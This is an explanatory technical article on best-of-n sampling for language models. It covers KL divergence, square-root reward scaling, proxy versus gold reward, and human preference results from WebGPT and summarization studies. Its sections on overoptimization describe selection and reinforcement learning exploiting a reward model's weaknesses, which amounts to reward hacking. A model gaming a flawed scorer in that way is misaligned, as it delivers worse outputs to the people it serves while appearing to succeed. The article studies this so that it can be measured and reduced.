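# How much best-of-n sampling improves language model outputs as n grows

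## What is best-of-n sampling, and how are its returns measured?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n outputs for one prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring output. Researchers also call it rejection sampling or reranking. Drawing n outputs takes about n times as much computation as drawing one, so it matters how much the extra samples improve the output and whether they still improve it by the thousandth sample.

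One example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to search the web and write answers with references. The paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) includes the model's answer to a Reddit question about why people decided that certain words are "bad" and unfit for social settings. Producing this answer took three steps.

1. The program put the question to the model n times (here 64). The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ, and no attempt has access to any other.
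2. A scorer took the question together with one answer at a time and put out a number for each.
3. The program returned the answer with the highest number and discarded the rest.

The reference policy is the unmodified model, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. Best-of-n turns it into a new distribution, which is the same as the reference policy at n = 1 and concentrates on high-scoring outputs as n grows (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*). An output can be a whole session of work rather than a single piece of text. In WebGPT, it is a browsing session that ends with an answer, and in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one sample is an entire session of edits to a code repository.

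### Current uses

Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline that new training methods ought to compare well with. Because it does not change the model, it shows how much a reward signal can achieve through selection alone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this use and adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

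Developers also use best-of-n sampling to make training data. They generate several outputs per prompt, keep the best and fine-tune a model on those. Lambert puts successful implementations at 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling n candidate responses to each user request and having a judging model evaluate every pair. This use is called "rejection sampling", but the term is applied loosely, since some teams keep every output that meets set criteria instead of only the best one. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for instance, a candidate must reach a correct final answer and pass two further filters.

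Some coding tools let the user choose among several outputs. In *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, Gülen (June 2025) reported that OpenAI was testing a feature that produces several solutions at once and lets the programmer choose. In the code editor Cursor, the /best-of-n command runs one task on several different models, each in its own copy of the code. A "parent agent" comments on the results, and the user picks one. Cursor's command differs from the textbook method because the candidates come from several models instead of one reference policy, and because a person makes the choice. Below, k is the number of outputs that a person sees, and n is the number that a machine scores.

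### Proxy reward and gold reward

Nobody can write down a rule that finds the best answer to the question about bad words. The scorer for such prompts is usually a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and training adjusts the scores r until they predict those choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

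If a reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores carry information. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on around 16,000 comparisons.

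When an output is either right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. For example, a proof checker checks whether a formal proof is valid, and a test suite checks whether a program behaves as it should. Some verifiers are themselves trained models and can make mistakes.

The score used to select an output is called the proxy reward. It approximates something else, such as what people would prefer after a careful look, and the two can differ. An experiment on best-of-n therefore needs a second score to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. Human judgement is the natural choice, but it costs too much to collect for hundreds of thousands of outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy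 reward models on those labels. They could then compute the gold reward of any output. However, this gold reward is itself a model of human preference. An explanatory post by OpenAI also notes that even real human preferences can fail to capture what one cares about.

A small invented case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the model writes four answers, with these scores:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
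|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Best-of-4 returns D, which has a gold reward of 0.5, even though the batch also contained C, at 0.9. Drawing more samples makes the batch more likely to contain a very good answer, but the user receives the answer the scorer ranks highest, and a fallible scorer can rank a worse answer above the very good one.

### What the curves plot

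Studies of best-of-n report one of three outcomes as n increases.

Mean reward is the average score of the returned output over many prompts. The score may be the proxy or the gold reward, and a curve is hard to interpret without knowing which. Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the reference policy averages 0, and rescale the gold reward to a variance of 1.

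Win rate is how often a judge prefers the returned output to a single output from the reference policy, with a tie counted as half a win. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write it as

win rate = P(r(y) > r(y′)) + ½ · P(r(y) = r(y′)),

where y is the returned output, y′ the single one and r the true reward. A method that achieves nothing scores 50%. Sriraman and Block prefer this measure to mean reward for open-ended tasks, and their reason is a good one: if the only evidence about quality consists of comparisons, the numerical size of a reward is partly an artefact of the model fitted to them. Win rate depends on order alone. It does ignore margins, so a barely better answer counts for as much as a far better one. It also depends on the opponent. Some benchmarks use a strong outside model in place of the reference policy,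 and WebGPT's best answers won 56% of comparisons with human-written answers but 69% with the top answers on Reddit.

Pass rate, which applies to tasks with right and wrong answers, can mean either of two things. It can be the share of problems on which the returned output is correct, or it can be coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Brown and colleagues pair coverage with precision, their term for the ability to pick out the correct samples. For right-or-wrong tasks, the pass rate of the returned output and the win rate give the same information. If selection raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%, the win rate is 50% plus half the 40-point gain, or 70%.

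Many reward curves do not have n on the horizontal axis. They have the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs away from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y, π_ref is the reference policy and π the distribution after selection. In words: take an output from the new distribution, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average over outputs. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

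OpenAI's post gives an example in which the KL divergence is easy to calculate. Suppose we keep drawing from the reference policy until an output falls in some chosen set, and return that output. If the set holds one eighth of the probability, every output in it becomes eight times as likely and all others become impossible, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is log 8, which is 3 bits or 2.08 nats. Best-of-8 is less strict, and its divergence is about 1.2 nats by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n that Gao and colleagues use. KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from the reference policy, not how good the outputs are. Gao and colleagues observe that changes unrelated to quality also increase it, and they advise against using it to compare different optimization methods.

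### Estimating the whole curve from one batch

Best-of-1,000 can be measured by drawing 1,000 outputs, finding the gold reward of the selected one, and repeating until the average settles. A hundred repeats use 100,000 outputs per prompt and give only one point on the curve. An appendix to the WebGPT paper by Nakano and colleagues describes a method that needs fewer outputs. It draws N outputs once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and averages the selected output's gold reward over every possible subset of size n. This average is unbiased even though the subsets overlap, because the outputs are independent draws and each subset is equivalent to a fresh batch of n.

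Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the N outputs by proxy reward, from rank 1 (worst) to rank N (best). The output at rank i wins a subset exactly when it belongs to the subset and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then rank i wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, and the estimate is

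Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (gold reward of the output at rank i), for i from n to N.

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six subsets, and the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For the four invented answers this gives 0.7/6 + 2 × 0.9/6 + 3 × 0.5/6 = 0.67. The same four answers yield estimates for every n up to 4:

| n | Proxy reward of the returned answer | Gold reward of the returned answer | Gold reward of the best answer in the batch |
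|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

As n grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward of the returned answer peaks at n = 2 and then drops below its starting point. This is a small example of overoptimization, in which selecting too hard on the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. The last column assumes an infallible scorer, so it can never fall as n grows. Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar split in real data. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, and found that the mean score of the selected response kept rising with n while its accuracy peaked and then declined.

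The top-ranked output always has weight n/N, so at n = N/2 a single output per prompt carries half the estimate. Estimates for large n are therefore much noisier than those for small n unless the study averages over many prompts. Repeated answers need a correction, which Schweisthal and colleagues supply. If L outputs score below a given answer and E score no higher than it (its own copies included), the weight of that answer is [C(E, n) − C(L, n)] / C(N, n). The method also requires a gold reward for every output that might win. Nakano and colleagues did not have that many human ratings, so they used a second reward model, which they had trained on separate data. They expected it to overstate human preference once n became large enough.

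The corresponding estimator for coverage comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's original Codex model. Draw N samples for a problem and count the correct ones, c. A subset of k samples fails only if all its members come from the N − c wrong ones, so

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k),

averaged over problems. With N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 subsets and 56 of them contain no correct sample, which gives 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate of 20% and computes 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. They drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Their formula remains the standard one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recent handbook,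 presents it unchanged.

Pass@k is the score best-of-k would achieve if an oracle that knew the unit tests picked the sample. Chen and colleagues measured how far an ordinary scorer falls short of that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which doesn't require running any tests, solved 44.5%, or about a sixth of the possible improvement over one sample. Scoring by total log-probability, which penalizes long programs, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

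Later reports do not always make clear which of these numbers they give. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) does so for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by plotting separate lines for a majority vote among the samples, the choice of a learned scoring model, and pass@N. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's headline score of 84.8%, which used the compute equivalent of 256 samples, is for answers the scoring model selected without access to the correct ones.

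## Why does reward grow roughly as the square root of KL divergence?

The reward of the selected output climbs steeply over the first few samples and then flattens as n grows, but the proxy reward rises almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. This is mostly because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows like log n, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows like the square root of log n. Both facts rest on assumptions that language model outputs only partly meet.

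### How far selection moves the distribution

An output's rank is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. If no two outputs tie, a random output's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has a rank below a given value u only when all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is the density of the best output's rank. A random output's rank has density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, the best outputs become four times as likely and the median output half as likely.

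The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that win:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u among winners).

Among winners, log u averages −1/n, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL by the formula, in nats | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

The result depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) therefore replaces the scores with draws from an exponential distribution, whose maximum is easy to analyze.

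The leading term, log n, is the divergence of a rule that keeps only the top 1/n of outputs, like the one-eighth example from OpenAI's post. Best-of-n has a divergence up to one nat lower because weaker outputs can still win. At n = 64, more than a third of winners come from below the top 1/64. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly half of the winners still come from the top 1%.

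Even a large n produces little divergence. Beyond the first few samples, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many outputs, and reaching a total of 10 nats takes about 60,000 outputs. The same post describes this as the method's main limitation.

### Repeated outputs make the true divergence smaller

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though papers on best-of-n had treated it as exact for years. The derivation above assumes that scores never tie, but they do tie when a language model produces the same output twice.

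Their counterexample is a model with just two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The exact divergence is then

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This comes to 0.13 nats at n = 2 and 0.46 at n = 4, and it can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. By n = 10 the method already returns 1 in all but one batch in 1,024, so later draws have almost nothing left to change.

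The size of the error depends on how likely repeats are. If δ is the highest probability that the model gives to any one output, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a model that gives no answer a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats, too little to notice on a plot. Long open-ended answers presumably have probabilities this low, but short factual answers are more likely to repeat. Using Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was no longer accurate once n reached about 20. Rare outputs can also make the exact divergence curve irregular. In one constructed case, the model has five possible outputs, and the best one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence levels off early and rises again only near n = 10,000, when that output begins to appear in the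 samples.

Researchers still use the formula to convert n into nats. For instance, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes raising n from 1 to 405 as a sweep from 0 to 5 nats. The horizontal axis of such a plot is best read as a rescaled n. The true divergence is never larger than the plotted one, so best-of-n obtains at least as much reward per nat as these plots show.

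### The largest possible win rate

Win rate also depends only on how the outputs rank, so it has a ceiling that holds for every distribution of scores. If best-of-n draws n outputs and its opponent draws one, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n holds the best one with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate against the reference policy cannot exceed this. It is lower when the scorer disagrees with the judge. The ceiling is 67% at n = 2, 80% at n = 4, 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.9% at n = 1,000.

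Ties also lower the win rate. In the two-output example, it approaches only 75%, because the opponent produces a 1 half of the time too, and each such tie counts as half a win.

The ceiling on win rate against the reference policy is already 94% at n = 16, so win rate can barely show the gains from further samples. Comparing n = 64 with n = 1,000 requires either a stronger opponent or measuring reward instead of win rate.

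The same paper compares best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until an output scores above a fixed threshold. If the threshold admits the top eighth of outputs, the rule has the same KL divergence as the one-eighth example, 2.08 nats. It takes eight draws on average and wins 93.75% of comparisons. Best-of-n reaches the same win rate with less divergence but more draws. Best-of-15, for example, also wins 93.75% of comparisons, with a divergence of 1.77 nats and 15 draws.

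### The highest of n normal draws

Unlike win rate, mean reward depends on the distribution of scores. Analyses usually assume that, for a given prompt, the scores of the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution. The selected output then scores, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, m(n) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For large n, it has to be computed by numerical integration.

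If rewards are normally distributed, a rough argument explains the square root. The density at x standard deviations above the mean is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The best of n draws lies near the point that only about one draw in n would exceed, which is where e^(−x²/2) is about 1/n. Solving for x gives √(2 log n). Since log n is close to the KL divergence, the gain in reward is close to √(2·KL) standard deviations.

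| n | m(n) | √(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

From n = 2 to n = 1,000, m(n) stays between 91% and 94% of √(2·KL). The ratio changes so little that a plot of m(n) against √KL looks straight, although it bends very slightly upward.

The simpler expression √(2 log n) is less accurate at practical values of n. At n = 1,000, it gives 3.72, while the true figure is 3.24. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses the standard correction from extreme value theory, which subtracts (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)) and lowers the estimate to 3.12. This corrected value is the centre of a skewed distribution whose mean is somewhat higher.

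The table shows steeply diminishing returns from sampling more outputs. Going from 1 output to 4 adds 1.03 standard deviations, from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds 0.58, even though each step requires four times as many additional outputs as the one before.

### Why no method can beat the square root

The column √(2·KL) turns out to be more than a good approximation. Mroueh proves that it is a ceiling, for best-of-n and for every other way of changing the output distribution, as long as the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy. This condition means, roughly, that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, for some σ and every number λ,

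log E[e^(λ(r − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where r is the reward of a reference output, μ its mean and E the average over outputs. A normal distribution meets the condition with equality, and σ is then its standard deviation.

The proof takes three steps.

1. A general inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, relates averages under two distributions. For any function f of the output, the average of f under the new distribution is at most KL + log E[e^f], where E still refers to the reference policy.
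2. Choose f = λ(r − μ) with λ positive. The left side becomes λ times the gain in mean reward, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.
3. This holds for every positive λ, so it holds for the one that makes the right side smallest, λ = √(2·KL)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and their sum is σ√(2·KL).

The argument does not depend on the method of optimization, and Mroueh writes that a better algorithm cannot break this barrier. The result also holds under the correction by Beirami and colleagues. If repeats make the true KL smaller than the formula gives, the true ceiling is also lower, so the ceiling computed from the formula remains a valid upper bound.

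When rewards are normally distributed, exponential tilting exactly reaches the ceiling of σ√(2·KL). It multiplies the probability of each output by e^(λr) and rescales. This raises the mean reward by λσ² without changing the spread, at a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a distribution of this form. Best-of-n falls 6 to 9% short of the ceiling for n up to 1,000, so a better method could gain little more reward at the same divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) describes a version that closes part of the gap by picking among the n outputs at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked.

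### What happens when the scores are not normal

A uniform distribution has an upper limit, so drawing more samples soon adds little. An exponential distribution has many more extreme values than a normal one. The best of n draws averages exactly √3·(n − 1)/(n + 1) standard deviations above the mean for the uniform distribution and 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for the exponential.

| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
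|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

At n = 4 the three gains differ by about 5%, but at n = 1,000 the exponential gain is nearly four times the uniform one. A few draws come mostly from the body of a distribution, which the standard deviation describes well enough. A thousand draws also reach its upper end, which the standard deviation barely describes.

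Mroueh also calculates the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, another measure of how far selection moves the outputs, and finds that it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in standard deviations cannot exceed the square root of this, whatever the distribution. This limit is 1.13 at n = 4, barely above what the three distributions achieve, but 22.3 at n = 1,000.

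There is no corresponding minimum gain. If one output in a thousand is excellent and all others are equally bad, best-of-4 gains only 0.09 standard deviations, because four samples rarely include an excellent one. The claim that shape hardly matters for small n therefore applies to scores that vary smoothly from output to output, but not to tasks where success is rare and all-or-nothing.

The gains also grow differently. The uniform gain levels off at 1.73, while the exponential gain is close to KL + 0.58 for large n. The exponential gain therefore rises linearly with KL divergence, and it exceeds the square-root ceiling by n = 16. This does not contradict Mroueh's theorem, because exponential tails are not sub-Gaussian. For a class of heavier tails called sub-gamma, which includes the exponential, Mroueh proves the looser ceiling σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where the constant c depends on how heavy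 the tail is. Reward should therefore grow linearly with √KL if its upper tail looks normal.

In extreme value theory, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes, the suitably rescaled maximum of many draws approaches a distribution in the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. The uniform case belongs to the Weibull family. Normal and exponential draws both belong to the Gumbel family, but their maxima grow at different rates, so the family alone does not determine how fast reward will rise.

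### A scorer that is only partly right

So far, "reward" has meant the score that best-of-n sampling maximizes, which is a proxy for the true quality of the output. The simplest model of how the two are related assumes that proxy reward and true quality are jointly normal. A scatter plot of the two, over many outputs for one prompt, then forms an elliptical cloud.

Let ρ be the correlation between them and σ the standard deviation of true quality. For jointly normal variables, an output whose proxy reward lies z standard deviations above average has a true quality that lies, on average, ρ·z standard deviations above average. Best-of-n selects an output with z = m(n) on average. Therefore

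true gain = ρ × m(n) × σ.

If the scorer's correlation with true quality is 0.5, best-of-64 improves true quality by 1.17 standard deviations. A perfect scorer would achieve that with five samples. At n = 1,000, the imperfect scorer reaches 1.62, about what a perfect one gets from 12 samples. A better scorer can help far more than extra samples because the gain is proportional to the correlation but grows only slowly with n, through m(n).

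Gao and colleagues state an equivalent rule in a different form. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward X plus independent noise Z and prove that, if both are normal, the share of the proxy gain that carries over to the gold reward is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The share of the apparent gain that is real is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, ρ is 0.71 and half of the apparent gain is real. At n = 64, the proxy reward then rises by 3.31 standard deviations of the gold reward, and the gold reward rises by 1.66 (0.71 × 2.34).

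The correlation in the rule must be measured among outputs for the same prompt. A reward model can look accurate on a mixed test set by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose among 64 answers to one question. The spread σ must also be measured within a prompt. If the language model gives nearly the same answer every time, σ is small and even a perfect scorer can improve the result only slightly.

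The assumption of joint normality is also more fragile than the formula suggests. Under it, true quality keeps rising with n for any positive correlation, but Gao and colleagues observed gold reward that peaks and then falls. The correlation is measured across all outputs, whereas best-of-64 draws nearly half its winners from the top 1% by proxy score. Gui and colleagues show that the expected true reward of best-of-n equals the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) over all ranks u, where Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u under the proxy. A defect in Q confined to the top percentile hardly changes the correlation but can determine the result at large n, as happens when scoring errors have heavy tails.

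### How well measured curves fit

The early evidence for the square-root law came from reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL during training. The lines for models of different sizes looked nearly parallel. If they are, the researchers noted, one could estimate how well a large model would do after reinforcement learning by training a small model and measuring the large one's performance beforehand.

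Bai and colleagues explained the relationship for small changes to the model. If training changes the output probabilities by a small amount ε, the mean reward changes in proportion to ε and the KL divergence in proportion to ε². Reward is then proportional to √KL, whatever the tails look like. This accounts for the start of the curve but does not explain why reward stays linear in √KL over several nats, which requires something like the normal tail. Bai and colleagues also suggested, as one of their "bolder guesses", that the line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh proved such a bound for sub-Gaussian rewards.

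These runs are weaker evidence about best-of-n than the resemblance suggests. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so even if both methods produce straight lines, the slopes can be quite different.

Gao and colleagues tried to fit the proxy reward for best-of-n with a constant times √KL, but reported that this "did not work well", even though the curves looked similar. The measured curves were slightly concave, bending early and only later growing roughly in line with √KL. Adding a quadratic term improved the fit, but it predicted proxy rewards that were too low when extrapolated to higher divergences. They did not explain the exact shape of the curves.

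If scores were normally distributed, the curve would bend very slightly upward, as the table of m(n) shows, but the measured curves bend downward. Differences in mean and spread between prompts would not explain this, because averaging the curves that normal scores produce gives a curve of the same shape. The scores for individual prompts must therefore depart from the normal distribution.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, measured such distributions directly. They had the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete partial solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and scored the completions with a recent reward model. For each of two partial solutions, they collected 5,000 scores. The bodies of the distributions were often skewed, but the top 20% of scores closely followed the tail of a normal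 distribution. The tail fits had an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.996 and 0.999, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for normal fits to all the scores. Nine other partial solutions showed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues use this to predict the whole curve of reward against n from a small batch. They fit a normal distribution to only the highest scores and predict the reward of best-of-n as μ + σ·m(n), where μ and σ are the fitted mean and standard deviation. Because the fit describes the tail, μ and σ may differ from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.

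A score distribution with a skewed body and a normal upper tail could produce the shape that Gao and colleagues saw. If the skew comes from a long lower tail of bad outputs, the first few samples bring a quick gain because they let the scorer avoid those outputs. The curve then bends and follows μ + σ·m(n), which is nearly straight in √KL but has a gentler slope and does not pass through the origin. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two groups used different models and tasks, and a batch of 5,000 is too small to show how the upper tail behaves beyond its few most extreme scores.

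These curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the proxy reward climbs in steps because it changes only when a new best output appears. Gao and colleagues report results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". The proxy reward of the selected answer was 0.23 at n = 10, 0.65 at n = 30 and 0.90 at n = 100. It then stayed the same up to n = 1,000 and had reached only 0.95 by n = 30,000.

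The most extensive recent fit comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model treats responses as independent normal draws and adds a second limit to the one from KL. A reward model that has seen M comparisons has information about at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, selection can do no better than to find the best of about 2pM normal draws. The gain in true reward is then at most

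σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Increasing KL stops helping once it exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. To test this, researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

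The result rules out fast growth but is weaker evidence for the square root specifically. Plain log M fitted the same peaks with an R² of 0.990, and the difference from the square-root fit was not statistically significant. With noise added to the preference labels, log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The square root fitted better in every test only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M. The fit also concerns the amount of training data, so it supports the square-root law in KL only indirectly, through the theory behind both.

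## How much more do people like the best of n?

Most of the curves above come from experiments in which one reward model picks the outputs and another scores them. Few studies have asked people to judge the selected outputs, and even fewer have done so at several values of n. The two main studies, from 2020 and 2021, used GPT-3 or smaller related models. These models are outdated, but the studies show how much of a gain in reward people notice.

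### Summaries picked from up to 2,048

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied short summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They generated candidates with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, built like GPT-3 and fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then selected the highest-scoring summary from up to 2,048 candidates, and labelers judged the selected summaries. The experiment compared four scores: ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the one the post's author wrote, the project's two main reward models, and an earlier reward model with about three quarters as much training data.

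With ROUGE, labelers' preference peaked early and then fell quickly as n grew. With each reward model, it peaked substantially higher and at a larger n, and any later decline was much slower.

Even for summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers on only about 57% of comparisons. On the better summaries from a model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time. A large n presumably causes the same difficulty, because the scorer has to choose among candidates that are all fairly good.

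Unlike a new scorer, the main reward models were also trained on human comparisons of summaries that an earlier reward model had picked from as many as 512 candidates. Labelers had already corrected some of the mistakes that heavy selection brings out, so this training may be part of why the curves held up so well.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using the same reward models for both. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence.

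### WebGPT's answers

In the WebGPT study, Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare best-of-n answers with single answers from the same model. Each comparison took about ten minutes because the labelers checked whether the quoted sources supported the claims in both answers. The largest model had 175 billion parameters, and n was 4, 16 or 64. At n = 64, people preferred the best-of-n answer 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%.

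Part of that difference arises because the best-of-64 answer took 64 attempts and the reinforcement learning answer took one. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that many attempts let the model visit many more websites and let the reward model judge with hindsight what it found. They add that the reward model was trained mostly on single and best-of-n answers, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its weaknesses more easily. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

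### What a win rate of 68% implies

If the reward model were the judge, best-of-64 would win 64 comparisons in 65, or 98.5%. The gap between 98.5% and 68% roughly measures how well the reward model predicted people's opinions of the answers.

1. Suppose that each answer leaves a reader with an overall impression, and that for any one question these impressions and the reward scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages.
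2. The best of 64 answers has an average score of m(64) = 2.34, so the impression it leaves averages 2.34ρ. The impression left by a single answer averages 0.
3. The difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of about √2, or 1.41. (It is slightly smaller because winners' scores vary less than ordinary ones, but this hardly matters when ρ is small.)
4. The reader prefers the selected answer when the difference is positive. This happens with probability Φ(2.34ρ/1.41), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x.
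5. Φ(0.468) is 0.68, so ρ = 0.468 × 1.41 / 2.34 = 0.28.

The same formula gives a win rate for other values of n:

| n | Win rate if the scorer were the judge | Win rate with a correlation of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 58% |
| 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from a fit to the one human result at n = 64. By this calculation, reinforcement learning improved outputs about as much as picking the best of four.

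The correlation of 0.28 measures agreement with one person's judgment, so it is low partly because people disagree with each other. WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Under the same normal model, a scorer that perfectly predicted the part of the impression that labelers share would win about 94% of comparisons at n = 64. Disagreement between people therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, unless they agree much less when comparing answers from one model than they did on the mixed pairs behind the 73% figure.

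Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50% but has little effect on the implied correlation. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, and people declared a tie when the difference was too small to notice, the implied correlation would be 0.29 instead of 0.28. Sampling error matters more, since a true win rate of 64% would imply a correlation of 0.22 and one of 72% would imply 0.35.

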